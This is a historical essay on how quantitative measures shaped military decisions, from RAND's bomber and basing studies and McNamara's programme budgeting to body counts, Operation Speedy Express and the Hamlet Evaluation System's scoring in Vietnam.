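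If another clerk only answers calls, the same $5 bonus raises her day from eight hours to nine and the value of her work from $160 to $180. Most goal-setting experiments resemble her job, because they set a goal for one task and measure the result by the same quantity. They are therefore good evidence that goals increase what they specify, but they would seldom detect a loss elsewhere. At Sears, honest diagnosis was a second task that the sales figures didn't measure. Kondrasuk's review, as OpenStax summarizes it, also found that management by objectives worked better over periods of less than two years and in organizations without direct contact with customers. That fits the model, since a decline in service is hard to measure and customers may take a while to leave.

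The fit is not proof, because Holmström and Milgrom wrote about pay, while the truck drivers responded to a goal with no pay attached. A goal may draw attention to one task much as a bonus does, but their model doesn't establish that.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing work so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a fixed wage. The airline could have one clerk take calls and another correct bookings. Deming distrusted divisions like this and wanted companies to break down the barriers between departments. The clerk on calls would be the first to hear about a wrong booking, and every minute she spent explaining it to her colleague would reduce her bonus.

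## How did RAND choose between weapons, and what did its calculations leave out?

RAND's analysts imagined a future war, estimated what each possible force would cost and how much damage it would do, and recommended the force that did best on a chosen test. Their advice depended on the test and on guesses about the enemy, and there was no battle to correct either. These problems badly weakened a 1950 study of bombers. They did less harm to a 1954 study of bomber bases, because its analysts looked for a choice that would still be good if their guesses were wrong.

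### A war without records

Coastal Command's analysts could study photographs of attacks, recommend a correction and learn within months whether it had worked. But RAND was advising on weapons the Air Force would have to keep for ten or fifteen years. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, considers this much harder than the problems Blackett faced, because no current operation could supply feedback.

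Equations had to replace the photographs. Edwin Paxson, who led the bomber study, and his assistant Edward Quade modelled a duel between a Soviet fighter and an American bomber. In their model, a fighter attacking from one position had a 60 per cent chance of shooting down the bomber. During the war, fighters in that position had succeeded about 2 per cent of the time. A bomber attacked three times would have a 6 per cent chance of surviving by the model's figure and a 94 per cent chance by the wartime figure.

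The enemy could also adapt. When the Germans ordered their U-boats to cross the Bay of Biscay submerged, Coastal Command saw the effect in its U-boat sightings. But RAND's analysts had to assume in advance where Soviet commanders would put their fighters and how many atomic bombs they would use on American airfields. They had little information. The newest target photographs of the Soviet Union available to American planners were German ones from 1942 and 1943.

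### Paxson's cheap bombers

Paxson had done operations research for the Eighth Air Force and, like some of RAND's founders, he hoped for a mathematical science of war. His team assumed a fixed amount of bomb material and a fixed sum of money to buy and run a force for four years. They then looked for the combination of bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in a single strike on Soviet industry. By March 1950 they had compared more than 400,000 combinations.

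They used three tests:

- damage for a fixed cost, without regard to losses
- damage per pound of aircraft lost
- damage per aircrew lost

The tests based on cost and on pounds of aircraft both favoured a turboprop (a propeller aircraft driven by a turbine) weighing about 107,000 pounds. The test based on aircrews favoured one weighing about 170,000 pounds. Either way, Paxson advised buying large numbers of fairly cheap propeller aircraft instead of jets.

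General George Kenney of the Air University, the Air Force's staff college, was dismayed and had his staff write a detailed critique. They argued that jets would be more efficient if the Air Force had more money, and that a single-strike calculation left out the value of bombers that returned and could fly again.

Suppose the same budget buys either 100 turboprops, half of which survive each mission, or 60 jets, four-fifths of which survive. Each surviving plane destroys one target per mission.

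| | Targets destroyed in one strike | Targets destroyed in three strikes | Crews lost in the first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 turboprops | 50 | 88 | 50 |
| 60 jets | 48 | 117 | 12 |

On a single strike, the turboprops destroy two more targets but lose 38 more crews. Some accounts' claim that Paxson gave no value to airmen's lives is true only of the test based on cost. The test based on aircrews counted them and led to a different aircraft. Paxson's team had no agreed way to weigh one result against the other.

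Watts thinks the Air Force was right to reject the advice, and points to the long service of the B-52, a jet bomber still flying when he wrote. This is good evidence that jets were a sound investment, but it cannot show which aircraft would have done the most damage in one strike in the 1950s. Critics of the advice within the Air Force also had their own decisions to defend, because the service had ordered its first 87 B-47 jet bombers in 1948. Their argument about the budget was stronger. President Truman had proposed $14.3 billion for defence in the year to June 1950. After North Korea invaded the South that month, the Defense Department's budget authority rose to more than $47 billion for the following year.

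### The criterion problem

RAND's economists thought Paxson's tests were the problem. Charles Hitch, who ran their department, and five colleagues argued in a January 1951 paper, *What Is the Best System?*, that nobody knew how to write down everything a nation gains and loses from a military force. Analysts therefore had to choose something narrower to maximize, and if they chose badly, they would find the best weapon only by accident. The economists called this choice the *criterion problem*. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that operations researchers usually solved it by assuming "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, a reply to the search theorist Bernard Koopman, he described the criterion problem as the central one in operations research.

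Nobody can analyse a whole war at once, so analysts have to solve part of it using a test suited to that part. They then risk *suboptimization*, which means improving one part of a system by its own measure while making the whole worse. For example, suppose that Atlantic convoys of 20 ships cross once a month and lose 5 per cent of their ships each time. Convoys of 80 lose only 1.25 per cent but take longer to assemble and unload, so they cross ten times a year. A naval staff judged by its losses would always choose the large convoys. But if the objective is to deliver cargo, the better choice depends on how long the country can wait. For every 100 ships at the start, the small convoys deliver 503 cargoes in six months and the large ones 482. Over a year, the small convoys deliver 873 and the large ones 934.

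Ratios of effect to cost caused particular trouble. Roland McKean, another RAND economist, compared an old bombing system that would destroy 10 targets for $1 billion with a new one that would destroy 200 for $50 billion. The old system destroys ten targets per billion dollars and the new one only four, but a country that chose the old system might lose the war cheaply. McKean's figures are in the first and last rows of this table, and the others are invented to fill out the example:

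| Money spent | Targets destroyed by the old system | Targets destroyed by the new system |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | 0 |
| $10 billion | 40 | 0 |
| $30 billion | 70 | 80 |
| $50 billion | 80 | 200 |

The old system at $1 billion has the best ratio in the table, but the new system destroys two and a half times as many targets on a fixed budget of $50 billion. If the goal is fixed at 80 targets, the new system costs $30 billion and the old one $50 billion. Ratios of damage to losses can mislead even more, because a force that bombs one undefended target and loses nothing has an infinite ratio.

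Paxson avoided this error by fixing the cost and comparing the damage done. But he still had to choose the budget, and the Air University's staff thought he had chosen the wrong one. Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, accepted that no formula could settle such questions. Watts quotes them as saying that military gains and costs usually have no common measure, so there is no generally acceptable way to subtract dollars or lost aircraft from targets destroyed.

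### Wohlstetter's bomber bases

In 1951 the Air Staff asked RAND about bases for its bombers. Albert Wohlstetter took up the question. He asked how many bombers would survive a Soviet attack under each basing arrangement, and what it would then cost to destroy Soviet targets with them, instead of comparing the cost of building and supplying airfields in different places. RAND completed the first results in 1953 and briefed the Air Force on them extensively. The full report, R-266, followed in April 1954.

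The main bomber, the B-47, could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and back. The bases in the United States were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from Soviet industry. Under the Air Force's earlier plan, about 1,600 B-47s would move overseas when war began and fight from there. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared an improved version of that plan with three alternatives:

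| Base system | Main expense or weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward bases overseas | Supplies, base defences and bombers destroyed on the ground | Middling against a small Soviet attack, but much more expensive against a large one |
| Overseas bases further back | Tanker aircraft as well as base defences | Worst |
| US bases with refuelling in the air | Tanker aircraft | Safe on the ground but very expensive |
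| US bases with refuelling stops overseas | Protected refuelling bases | Cheapest, and little affected by the size of the attack |

Refuelling in the air was expensive because extra range required more tankers. A B-47 force cost three times as much at 3,600 nautical miles as at its ordinary range, and ten times as much at 5,200. By contrast, a refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s. In one hypothetical campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets, a force that refuelled in the air cost 3.2 times as much as one that refuelled on the ground.

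Bombers that stopped overseas for only two or three hours, at irregular times, were also hard to catch on the ground. Bombers based overseas had little chance of escape, because most of the bases were within 100 miles of the sea and would get very little warning. An attack with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers at home if it came as a surprise, but less than 20 per cent if the crews had time to fly them away. Wohlstetter and colleagues wanted unidentified aircraft on the radar to trigger an evacuation automatically, even if that meant two or three false alarms a year.

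The cost per surviving bomber could justify defences that an accountant looking only at purchase costs would have rejected. Better defences at the overseas bases raised the cost of each bomber the Air Force bought by 30 per cent but cut the cost of each one that survived to fight by 35 per cent, so the share that survived must have doubled. For example, if a bomber costs $100 and a quarter survive, each survivor costs $400. If it costs $130 and half survive, each survivor costs $260.

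Wohlstetter and colleagues admitted that they had "no reliable knowledge" of what the Soviet Union could do in 1956, so they tried several guesses. Against 200 Soviet bombers with 30 bombs, the forward bases were a middling choice. Against 400 bombers with 120 bombs, they cost as much as refuelling in the air. The refuelling stops ranked first in both cases. They also ranked first whether the analysts held the task fixed and compared costs or held the budget fixed and compared targets destroyed.

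The gap was wider with a fixed budget because defences can be overwhelmed. If Soviet fighters can shoot down at most 100 bombers, a force of 150 gets 50 through and a force of 200 gets 100 through. A system that spends less on tankers can buy more bombers, and the number that get through rises by a larger proportion than the number bought. This result also depends on a guess about the fighters, but using both tests made it less likely that the choice of criterion had determined the answer.

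Wohlstetter and colleagues were probably wrong in at least one assumption, that the Soviet Tu-4 bomber could reach bases in the United States on a one-way flight. According to Watts, it could not have reached even the north-eastern United States on a one-way flight from the Kola Peninsula, in the far north-west of Russia. If so, bombers at home were safer than the study suggested, which strengthens its main recommendation but weakens the case for urgent evacuation measures in that region. The correction does not make the overseas operating bases any safer, because they were all within the Tu-4's ordinary range.

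The study's recommendations also soon became outdated. In February 1954, two months before the full report came out, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) found in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the recommended defences would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have such missiles by the end of the decade.

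Most of the calculations considered only Soviet industrial targets, although the analysts granted that overseas bases had an advantage against an advancing army. The bases also mattered to allies. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter called the bases indispensable and said that a 1958 article of his had dealt at length with only one of their functions, supporting the bomber force. Treating the cheapest way to bomb Soviet factories as a complete policy on overseas bases would have been the mistake Hitch warned about.

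The Air Force moved towards refuelling stops, but RAND's influence on this change is hard to judge. Heavy bombers already used overseas bases in a similar way, and the Air Force had begun to change its plans for some medium bombers before RAND's report appeared.

### Programme budgeting at the Pentagon

McNamara made Hitch comptroller of the Defense Department in 1961, and Alain Enthoven led Hitch's systems analysts. Until then, the Secretary of Defense had mostly divided the budget among the services and let each decide what to buy. The Navy's Polaris missiles and the Air Force's Minuteman missiles would attack many of the same targets, but instead of competing with each other for money, Polaris competed with destroyers and Minuteman with fighters.

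Hitch grouped spending by purpose instead. Both missiles went under strategic forces, where McNamara could compare them. The *planning, programming and budgeting system* had three stages. During planning, military and civilian staff set out the threats and the forces that might meet them. During programming, they compared the alternatives, and McNamara's decisions went into a plan that projected costs five years ahead. During budgeting, they sorted the plan's first-year costs back under the headings Congress used, such as personnel and procurement. A missile that needs $100 million for research this year may need $5 billion to build and operate, and a one-year budget leaves out most of that cost. In 1965 President Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt the system as well.

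Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019) quotes the defence writer Clark Murdock as saying that the analysts relied on basic economic ideas such as marginal cost. Murdock added that Enthoven used to say students learn the necessary theory in their second year but do not believe it until they have a doctorate.

In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry, and that doubling the number to 800 would raise this only to 77 per cent. But the objective was to deter Soviet leaders from attacking, and these estimates could not show whether that required threatening three-quarters of their industry or much less.

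### The TFX

The TFX fighter-bomber, later called the F-111, became the most disputed purchase of McNamara's time. The Air Force wanted an aircraft that could fly fast and very low over long distances. The Navy wanted one that could circle high above its ships carrying long-range missiles and was light enough to land on a carrier. In 1961 McNamara ordered the two services to share a design, which he expected to save about $1 billion.

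Military evaluators preferred Boeing's proposal, but in November 1962 McNamara chose General Dynamics. He argued that its Air Force and Navy versions shared more parts, that its cost estimates were more realistic, and that Boeing's design was technically riskier. A Senate subcommittee investigated the following year. When the Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, asked for the cost analysis behind the decision, he learned that McNamara had relied on his own rough judgement.

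McNamara had reason to be sceptical of the bids, because contractors often promised more than they could deliver for the price. But the shared parts were a proxy for savings, and sharing them required compromises between the two versions. A saving of $1 billion came to about $590,000 for each of the roughly 1,700 aircraft then planned. If the compromises added more than that to the cost of each aircraft, the saving would disappear.

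The Navy's version grew too heavy, and in 1968 Congress refused to pay for its production. The Air Force's version had serious problems early on but became an effective long-range bomber. The manufacturer built only 563 aircraft of all types, at a much higher price than planned. Enthoven's analysts had little to do with the choice of contractor, although critics often blame systems analysis. A written comparison might have exposed the conflict between the two services' needs sooner, or at least given the evaluators something to respond to.

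### Whose figures counted

Enthoven and Smith defended systems analysis mainly by arguing that it put assumptions on paper, where other people could challenge them. The Air University's staff had been able to identify Paxson's budget and his single strike as the weak points because he had stated both. A general who simply declared that the country needed more bombers gave critics fewer stated assumptions to challenge.

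Military judgement had its own biases. For years, official estimates credited the Soviet army with 175 divisions, which made a defence of Europe without nuclear weapons look hopeless. Enthoven's analysts asked how an army about twice the size of the American one could have about ten times as many divisions. They concluded that Soviet divisions were much smaller and that many were seriously short of men. The inflated count had suited services that wanted larger budgets. Experience of earlier wars also did not settle questions about a nuclear one, which, as Enthoven reportedly pointed out to an Air Force general, neither of them had fought.

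Many officers accepted the analysis but resented the analysts' new position. A critic quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* (1963) thought analysts should advise the military but were now working "above the professional military level". The Pentagon's analysts advised McNamara, who could overrule the commanders, whereas the commander at Coastal Command had been free to ignore Blackett's section.

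Hitch's reasoning in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960) helps explain the change. He argued that analysts often cannot help with a low-level choice without also examining the higher objectives it serves. This is a sensible precaution against suboptimization, but it gives analysts a reason to question decisions that generals and politicians regard as theirs.

Publishing the assumptions only partly answered the critics, because challenging a model takes people, data and time. An officer who thought that a cheaper aircraft would damage morale or leave pilots unprepared for a surprise had no obvious way to include that objection in the calculation. Even when he could put a dollar figure on an objection, it went to civilians who had written the original study or worked with those who had.

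The services could hire analysts too, and the Air Force saw the value of this early. According to Watts, it rejected Paxson's bomber but embraced his method, partly because scientific-looking figures were useful in its fight with the Navy for money. Glenn Kent writes in *Thinking About America's Defense* that the research and engineering office in McNamara's Pentagon competed with the systems analysts. The office had Kent, then a brigadier general, analyse the full range of programmes for limiting the damage from a nuclear attack. Officers who learned the method could therefore win back some of their influence, but they had to argue in the analysts' terms.

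## What did body counts and hamlet scores do to decisions in Vietnam?

Some American divisions in Vietnam judged officers mainly by their count of enemy dead, which gave officers a reason to kill people without finding out who they were. Planners decided where to bomb partly by using hamlet scores, which a computer calculated from a questionnaire, and the best study of the results finds that the bombing strengthened the guerrillas. The best-documented damage from both measures came after McNamara left the Pentagon at the end of February 1968.

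### Attrition and the crossover point

Armies in the Second World War could measure progress by the territory they took, a contrast that HistoryNet's *Measuring the Metrics Problem in Vietnam* draws. South Vietnam had no front line. The Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas fighting the South Vietnamese government, lived among the population, and American troops who cleared a valley usually left it again. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces there from 1964 to 1968, fought a war of attrition instead. He aimed for the *crossover point*, which Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, define as the point where Viet Cong deaths and defections exceed new recruits. North Vietnam was also sending its own soldiers south, so the monthly sum was

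change in enemy strength = recruits + arrivals from the North − killed − captured or defected

Estimating whether the enemy force was shrinking required a count of the dead, and the estimate was very sensitive to that count. If the enemy gained 7,000 men in a month, 1,000 surrendered or defected, and American and South Vietnamese units reported 7,000 killed, the enemy force would appear to have shrunk by 1,000. But if 2,000 of the reported dead were civilians or never existed, it would have grown by 1,000.

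In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Johnson that his forces seemed to have reached the crossover point everywhere except in the two northernmost provinces. But his headquarters and the CIA could not agree on how many enemy fighters there were, partly because the military wanted to exclude part-time village militia from the total.

The communists also had considerable control over their own losses. In May 1967 Alain Enthoven, whose systems analysts had begun to study the war, sent McNamara a memorandum on Westmoreland's request for up to 200,000 more troops. Enthoven reported that communist forces started more than nine in ten of the company-sized firefights, so they could probably hold their losses to about 2,000 a week by declining to fight, whatever the size of the American force. On the most favourable assumptions, the extra troops would raise enemy losses to about 400 a week more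 than the enemy could replace, and attrition would still take ten years. German U-boats had similarly frustrated Coastal Command by staying under water.

At the end of January 1968 the communists attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet offensive. The Viet Cong suffered heavy losses, so measured by attrition the offensive was an American success. But it also convinced many Americans that the war was far from won, and in March Johnson announced that he would not run for re-election.

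### From a patrol to Saigon

Patrols and helicopter crews reported body counts, which passed through company, battalion, brigade and division to headquarters in Saigon. Each level added up the reports from below, and few people above company level saw the bodies.

In a hypothetical firefight at dusk, a platoon finds four bodies and reports two more deaths because of trails of blood. A helicopter crew that fired on the same men claims five. The battalion adds the claims together and reports eleven dead. If one of the four bodies was a farmer's, and the wounded men who left the trails survived, the enemy has lost three men, and the report is wrong even though nobody lied.

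Many people had reason to inflate the body count. Douglas Kinnard, an Army officer who worked on operations analysis at the Saigon headquarters in 1966 and 1967, overheard a colonel tell a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. According to his obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), the general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't", apparently meaning that they could be replaced. An internal Army review in 1970 noted that service in Vietnam could make or destroy an officer's career. It found that where commanders also tied rest periods, leave and medals to the body count, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, would be "practically irresistible".

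The review responded to an anonymous letter from a sergeant in the 9th Infantry Division. The journalist Nick Turse found the letter in the National Archives and described it in Type Investigations (2008). In it, the sergeant explained how men in his unit got around two checks on the count. Artillery was not supposed to fire on populated areas, so when an observer refused to do so, the battalion commander would declare that his troops were in contact with the enemy. Dead guerrillas were also expected to leave weapons behind, and a unit had to hand in any weapon it reported capturing. The men therefore reported that bullets had destroyed the weapon or that it had fallen into a canal. The sergeant noted that they used the canal excuse even in the dry season, when many canals were empty.

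### What the generals thought

In 1974 Kinnard, by then retired and teaching political science, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Jones (2026) reports that 64 per cent, about 111 men, completed it. Of these, 61 per cent chose the answer that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American killed, a misleading way to estimate progress. Kinnard published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). He later told *The Washington Post* that 61 per cent had said the count was "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the answer they had chosen.

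More than a third of the generals did not reply. If all the non-respondents would have defended the counts, the share of generals who thought they were often inflated falls to 39 per cent. If all would have called them often inflated, it rises to 75. By 1974 a general also had some reason to blame the reporting system for a war that had gone badly. But many of the respondents were discrediting reports they had passed upward themselves, and some said bluntly why the reports were false. One wrote that many commanders had made false reports "to prevent their own relief" (their dismissal from command), according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*.

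The survey shows what senior officers believed, but it can't show how large the inflation was or how many of the dead were civilians.

### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, one of the most densely populated parts of the country. The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 Americans. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen people it reported killing.

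*Pacification's Deadly Price* reports two explanations from the military for why the division captured so few weapons (Buckley, 1972). An officer of the division said that helicopters and troops shot the guerrillas before they could reach their weapons, and a spokesman in Saigon said that many guerrillas had no weapon of their own. Buckley, a *Newsweek* correspondent, rejected both explanations because he found overwhelming evidence that virtually all the Viet Cong were well armed. An American official estimated that at least 5,000 of the dead were civilians. A later military estimate, which Turse reports in the BBC's *Was My Lai just one of many massacres in Vietnam War?*, went as high as 7,000. Even if 7,000 of the dead were civilians, the division captured only one weapon for every five of the others, so either many weapons disappeared or the count included deaths that never happened.

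The records of the civilian hospital in Ben Tre, a provincial capital in the area, are better evidence than any of these estimates, because nobody there stood to gain from a high count. During the operation the hospital treated 1,882 civilians with war wounds, 451 of them injured by Viet Cong fire and 1,431 by American or allied fire. In March, when the division claimed more than 3,000 enemy killed, a record for any American division, the hospital admitted 25 people wounded by the Viet Cong and 343 wounded by American or allied fire.

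Helicopter crews did much of the killing, often at night. The sergeant wrote that they would hover over a man in a field until he got scared and ran, and then shoot him for running. Louis Janowski, an adviser in the Delta, flew on similar missions and reported in 1970 that the Viet Cong made up about the same share of the dead as of the population. If that share was 8 per cent, about eight of every 100 reported enemy dead would have been guerrillas.

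The division's commander, Major General Julian Ewell, had taken over in the month McNamara left. A passage from a history of the war on Bookmate puts the division's kill ratio at 24 to 1 in the first month of Speedy Express, 68 to 1 in March (Turse gives 76) and 134 to 1 in April. The American average had been about 10 to 1. By April, the division was one of eight the Pentagon was tracking, but it accounted for a third of the enemy dead. The Army gave Ewell a larger command. By the reasoning behind Shewhart's control chart, a result so far from the others should be investigated before it is praised, as Blackett's group had done when coastal gun batteries seemed to shoot unusually well.

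Some officers tried to stop Ewell. Edwin Deagle, his former aide, warned him that looser rules for artillery would kill many civilians. He also analysed the division's records and found that one of its ten infantry battalions had captured 40 per cent of the weapons, six times the average for the other nine. That battalion may have met better-armed units, but the difference makes it harder to believe that guerrillas in the Delta simply had few weapons to capture.

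Ewell and his former chief of staff, Ira Hunt, denied that they had been obsessed with the body count and claimed that their methods had made the war less brutal. *Sharpening the Combat Edge: The Use of Analysis to Reinforce Military Judgment*, their 1974 book for the Army, describes those methods. They had studied which tactics produced the most kills and used those tactics more. The same procedure had helped Coastal Command against submarines, which were clearly military targets, but a man running across a rice field could have been a civilian.

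Speedy Express supported a campaign to extend government control before a peace settlement, and it also did well by that measure. In the province where the division concentrated its effort, Viet Cong control fell from 45 to 24 per cent. Buckley visited a village there that had 5,000 inhabitants before 1969 and none in 1970.

### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Officials measured that kind of control with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967. A hamlet was a settlement within a village. At first, American district advisers used their own impressions to grade each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the Pentagon hired a consulting firm to replace the advisers' judgement with a calculation.

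Advisers began filling in the revised system's questionnaire in July 1969. It had 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some answered monthly and others quarterly. Advisers and Vietnamese officials visited hamlets and interviewed people to get the answers. A computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels, and gave each hamlet a score from 1 to 5 for every group.

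It did this with Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities using new evidence. The computer started by treating the five classes as equally likely. For each question, it had a table of how probable each answer would be in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on. After each answer, it multiplied the old probability of each class by the probability of that answer in that class, then rescaled the results to add up to one. The invented figures below show what would happen if an adviser answered "no" when asked whether the Viet Cong had collected taxes.

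| Class | Points | Probability before | Chance of a "no" in such a hamlet | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20% | 95% | 38% |
| B | 4 | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| C | 3 | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| E | 1 | 20% | 5% | 2% |

Weighting the points by the new probabilities gives a score of 3.96, which rounds to 4, a B. Three further reassuring answers, scored with the same table, would raise it to 4.31, 4.48 and then 4.58, which rounds to 5, an A. The calculation treats every answer as separate evidence. If all four answers reflected the absence of the same tax collector, the last three would add very little evidence but would still raise the grade from B to A.

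The designers based the probability tables on officers' estimates, which they collected through a survey telling the officers they had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers disagreed widely. The designers threw out the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest. The calculation therefore replaced each adviser's impression of his own district with other officers' average estimate of what a typical answer meant.

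The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 made a 4. (Combinations of three followed a less symmetrical rule.) A hamlet with unrounded scores of 4.7 and 4.49 on two submodels would come out as a B, while one with 4.7 and 4.5 would come out as an A. Losses could also build up over successive rounds. Four submodel scores of 5, 5, 5 and 4 average 4.75, but the pairs would make a 5 and a 4, which would then make a 4. Planners saw only the final letter for each hamlet, so they couldn't tell whether a B had nearly been an A.

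The system was harder to cheat than the body count because the probability tables were secret, so an adviser who wanted a better letter grade did not know which answers would produce it. David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote in a memoir that overworked officers filled in the forms hastily and improved the answers over time to suggest progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that this was widespread, because scores tended to get worse during the years they studied. Whatever the measures' other flaws, their designers had considered political loyalty. The questions covered schools, local elections and taxes as well as guerrillas, and a separate survey from March 1970 asked villagers what they thought of the government and the war.

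### Bombing on either side of a threshold

Air Force planners used the hamlets' letter scores, along with troop movements and other factors, to choose targets for air strikes. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to immediate intelligence, and corps commanders planned most of these using flights already allotted to them by quota. A simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets cannot isolate the effect of the bombing, because planners bombed places where the guerrillas were already strong.

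Dell and Querubin got round this problem by using the way scores were rounded to letter grades. They found the secret probability tables among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington, and the answers on computer tapes that had survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. They used both to calculate the unrounded scores, which nobody had seen during the war, and compared hamlets that had just missed a better grade with hamlets that had just earned one. The two groups had been similar beforehand. In the following quarter, the share of months with strikes near inhabited areas was about 5 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold, compared with an average of 28 per cent. During a trial in 1969, when the computer produced scores but planners did not receive them, just missing a better grade made no difference to the bombing.

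From this they estimated what happened when a hamlet went from no strikes to the average level, which over the rest of the war meant strikes in 26 per cent of months:

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | up 27 points |
| Active Viet Cong political organization | 25% | up 25 points |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | up 9 points |
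| Village government collects taxes | 70% | down 25 points |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | down 16 points |

Guerrilla squads were local part-time fighters, so the increase is unlikely to reflect only Viet Cong troops moving in from elsewhere. Bombing also lowered a hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely. If planners took the lower score as proof that the area needed more strikes, they were reacting partly to the effects of earlier strikes.

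The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Missing a better letter grade raised a hamlet's share of months with strikes by only 4.4 points over the rest of the war, so Dell and Querubin had to scale that difference up about sixfold to reach the average level of bombing. Allowing for error, their estimate of the effect on guerrilla squads ranges from roughly 5 to 49 points. The direction of the effects is more certain, because opinion surveys and separate military records show a similar pattern.

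The estimates apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a borderline score. Where planners had good intelligence about an enemy base, they would have bombed the hamlet regardless of its letter grade, and those strikes may have worked better. Four-fifths of the borderline cases lay between A and B or between B and C, so the study provides the most evidence about bombing in places that were already fairly safe.

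Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between an area under the Marines and one under the Army. The Army favoured heavy firepower and measured enemy dead, kill ratios and ammunition used. The Marines put small units into villages and measured the work they did there. Hamlets just inside the Marines' area had fewer attacks, and their residents had better opinions of the Americans. Because the two services also fought differently, the comparison can't isolate the effect of what they measured.

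### Was it McNamara's fallacy?

In the popular account, McNamara brought his faith in numbers to Vietnam and was misled by them. Pimentel (2025), for example, describes a man who believed that the right data could solve any problem and who measured success by body counts and tons of bombs. McNamara did demand figures, and his demands disillusioned Kinnard. McCann (2017), in *'Killing Is our Business and Business Is Good'*, argues that McNamara's public statements used body counts, captured weapons and cleared areas to present a façade of progress.

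The body count came from the military, which had used similar tallies in Korea. According to HistoryNet, General Frederick Weyand, who led a division under Westmoreland, called attrition, the body count and "search and destroy" missions the holy trinity of Westmoreland's approach. But McNamara helped make attrition official policy. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, he and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, approved the goal of, by the end of the year, inflicting losses as fast as the enemy could field men.

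McNamara had already begun to doubt that this would work. After visiting Saigon in November 1965, he told Johnson that the larger force he recommended would not guarantee success, that American deaths could reach 1,000 a month, and that there was an even chance of a stalemate at a higher level of fighting in early 1967. In October 1966 he reported that the enemy seemed able to more than replace its losses and that the effort to win over the countryside had, if anything, gone backward. He concluded from the figures he had that attrition was failing, and his analysts reached the same conclusion in May 1967. Enthoven later complained that Washington had done too little systematic analysis of the war and that hardly anyone had asked his office to examine the strategy.

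A story about Edward Lansdale, an Air Force officer and expert on guerrilla warfare, seems to show the opposite, but it cannot show what McNamara thought by 1966. In the story, McNamara showed Lansdale a list of things to measure, and Lansdale said it left out the "x-factor", the feelings of the Vietnamese people. McNamara pencilled it in, asked how to measure it, and rubbed it out when Lansdale could not tell him. The story appears to rest on Lansdale's own recollections, given to interviewers many years later, and versions differ on whether McNamara erased the words. Lansdale had lost influence at the Pentagon under McNamara, so he was not a neutral witness. Something like the conversation may well have happened, but it would date from the early 1960s, when McNamara was at his most confident.

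In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), McNamara defended counting much as he had in his commencement address, writing that "things you can count, you ought to count", including deaths in a war of attrition. His early claim that every quantitative measure pointed towards victory went further, because it treated the measures as sufficient. By late 1965 he can be faulted less for trusting the measures than for recommending more troops and expressing confidence in public when he knew that the war might not be winnable. He was less directly responsible for Speedy Express and for bombing by the revised hamlet scores, since both came after he had resigned and no longer supervised the commanders.

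### One bad measure or too many?

Gregory Daddis, an Army officer and historian, thinks the usual story exaggerates the importance of the body count. *A Problem of Metrics* (Daddis, 2009) argues that the vast number of reports from the Pentagon and the Saigon headquarters does not support the claim that it was the Army's main indicator. Staffs also tracked roads, defections, weapons, hamlets and days of operations. The description of his later book, *No Sure Victory* (Daddis), attributes the failure to collecting a great deal of data and analysing too little of it. On this view, the Army had no tested explanation of how changes in any of these figures would make South Vietnam able to survive without American troops.

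The number of reports does not show how much each figure mattered. A headquarters could receive a hundred indicators a month while a battalion commander worried about one, because his job depended on it. William Taylor, a major in the 9th Division, remembered that "body count was everything" there, but Weyand said that he did not know his division's body count and did not much care. The popular account and Daddis's may therefore both be right about different parts of the Army. The damage was worst where a commander chose one figure and based promotions on it.

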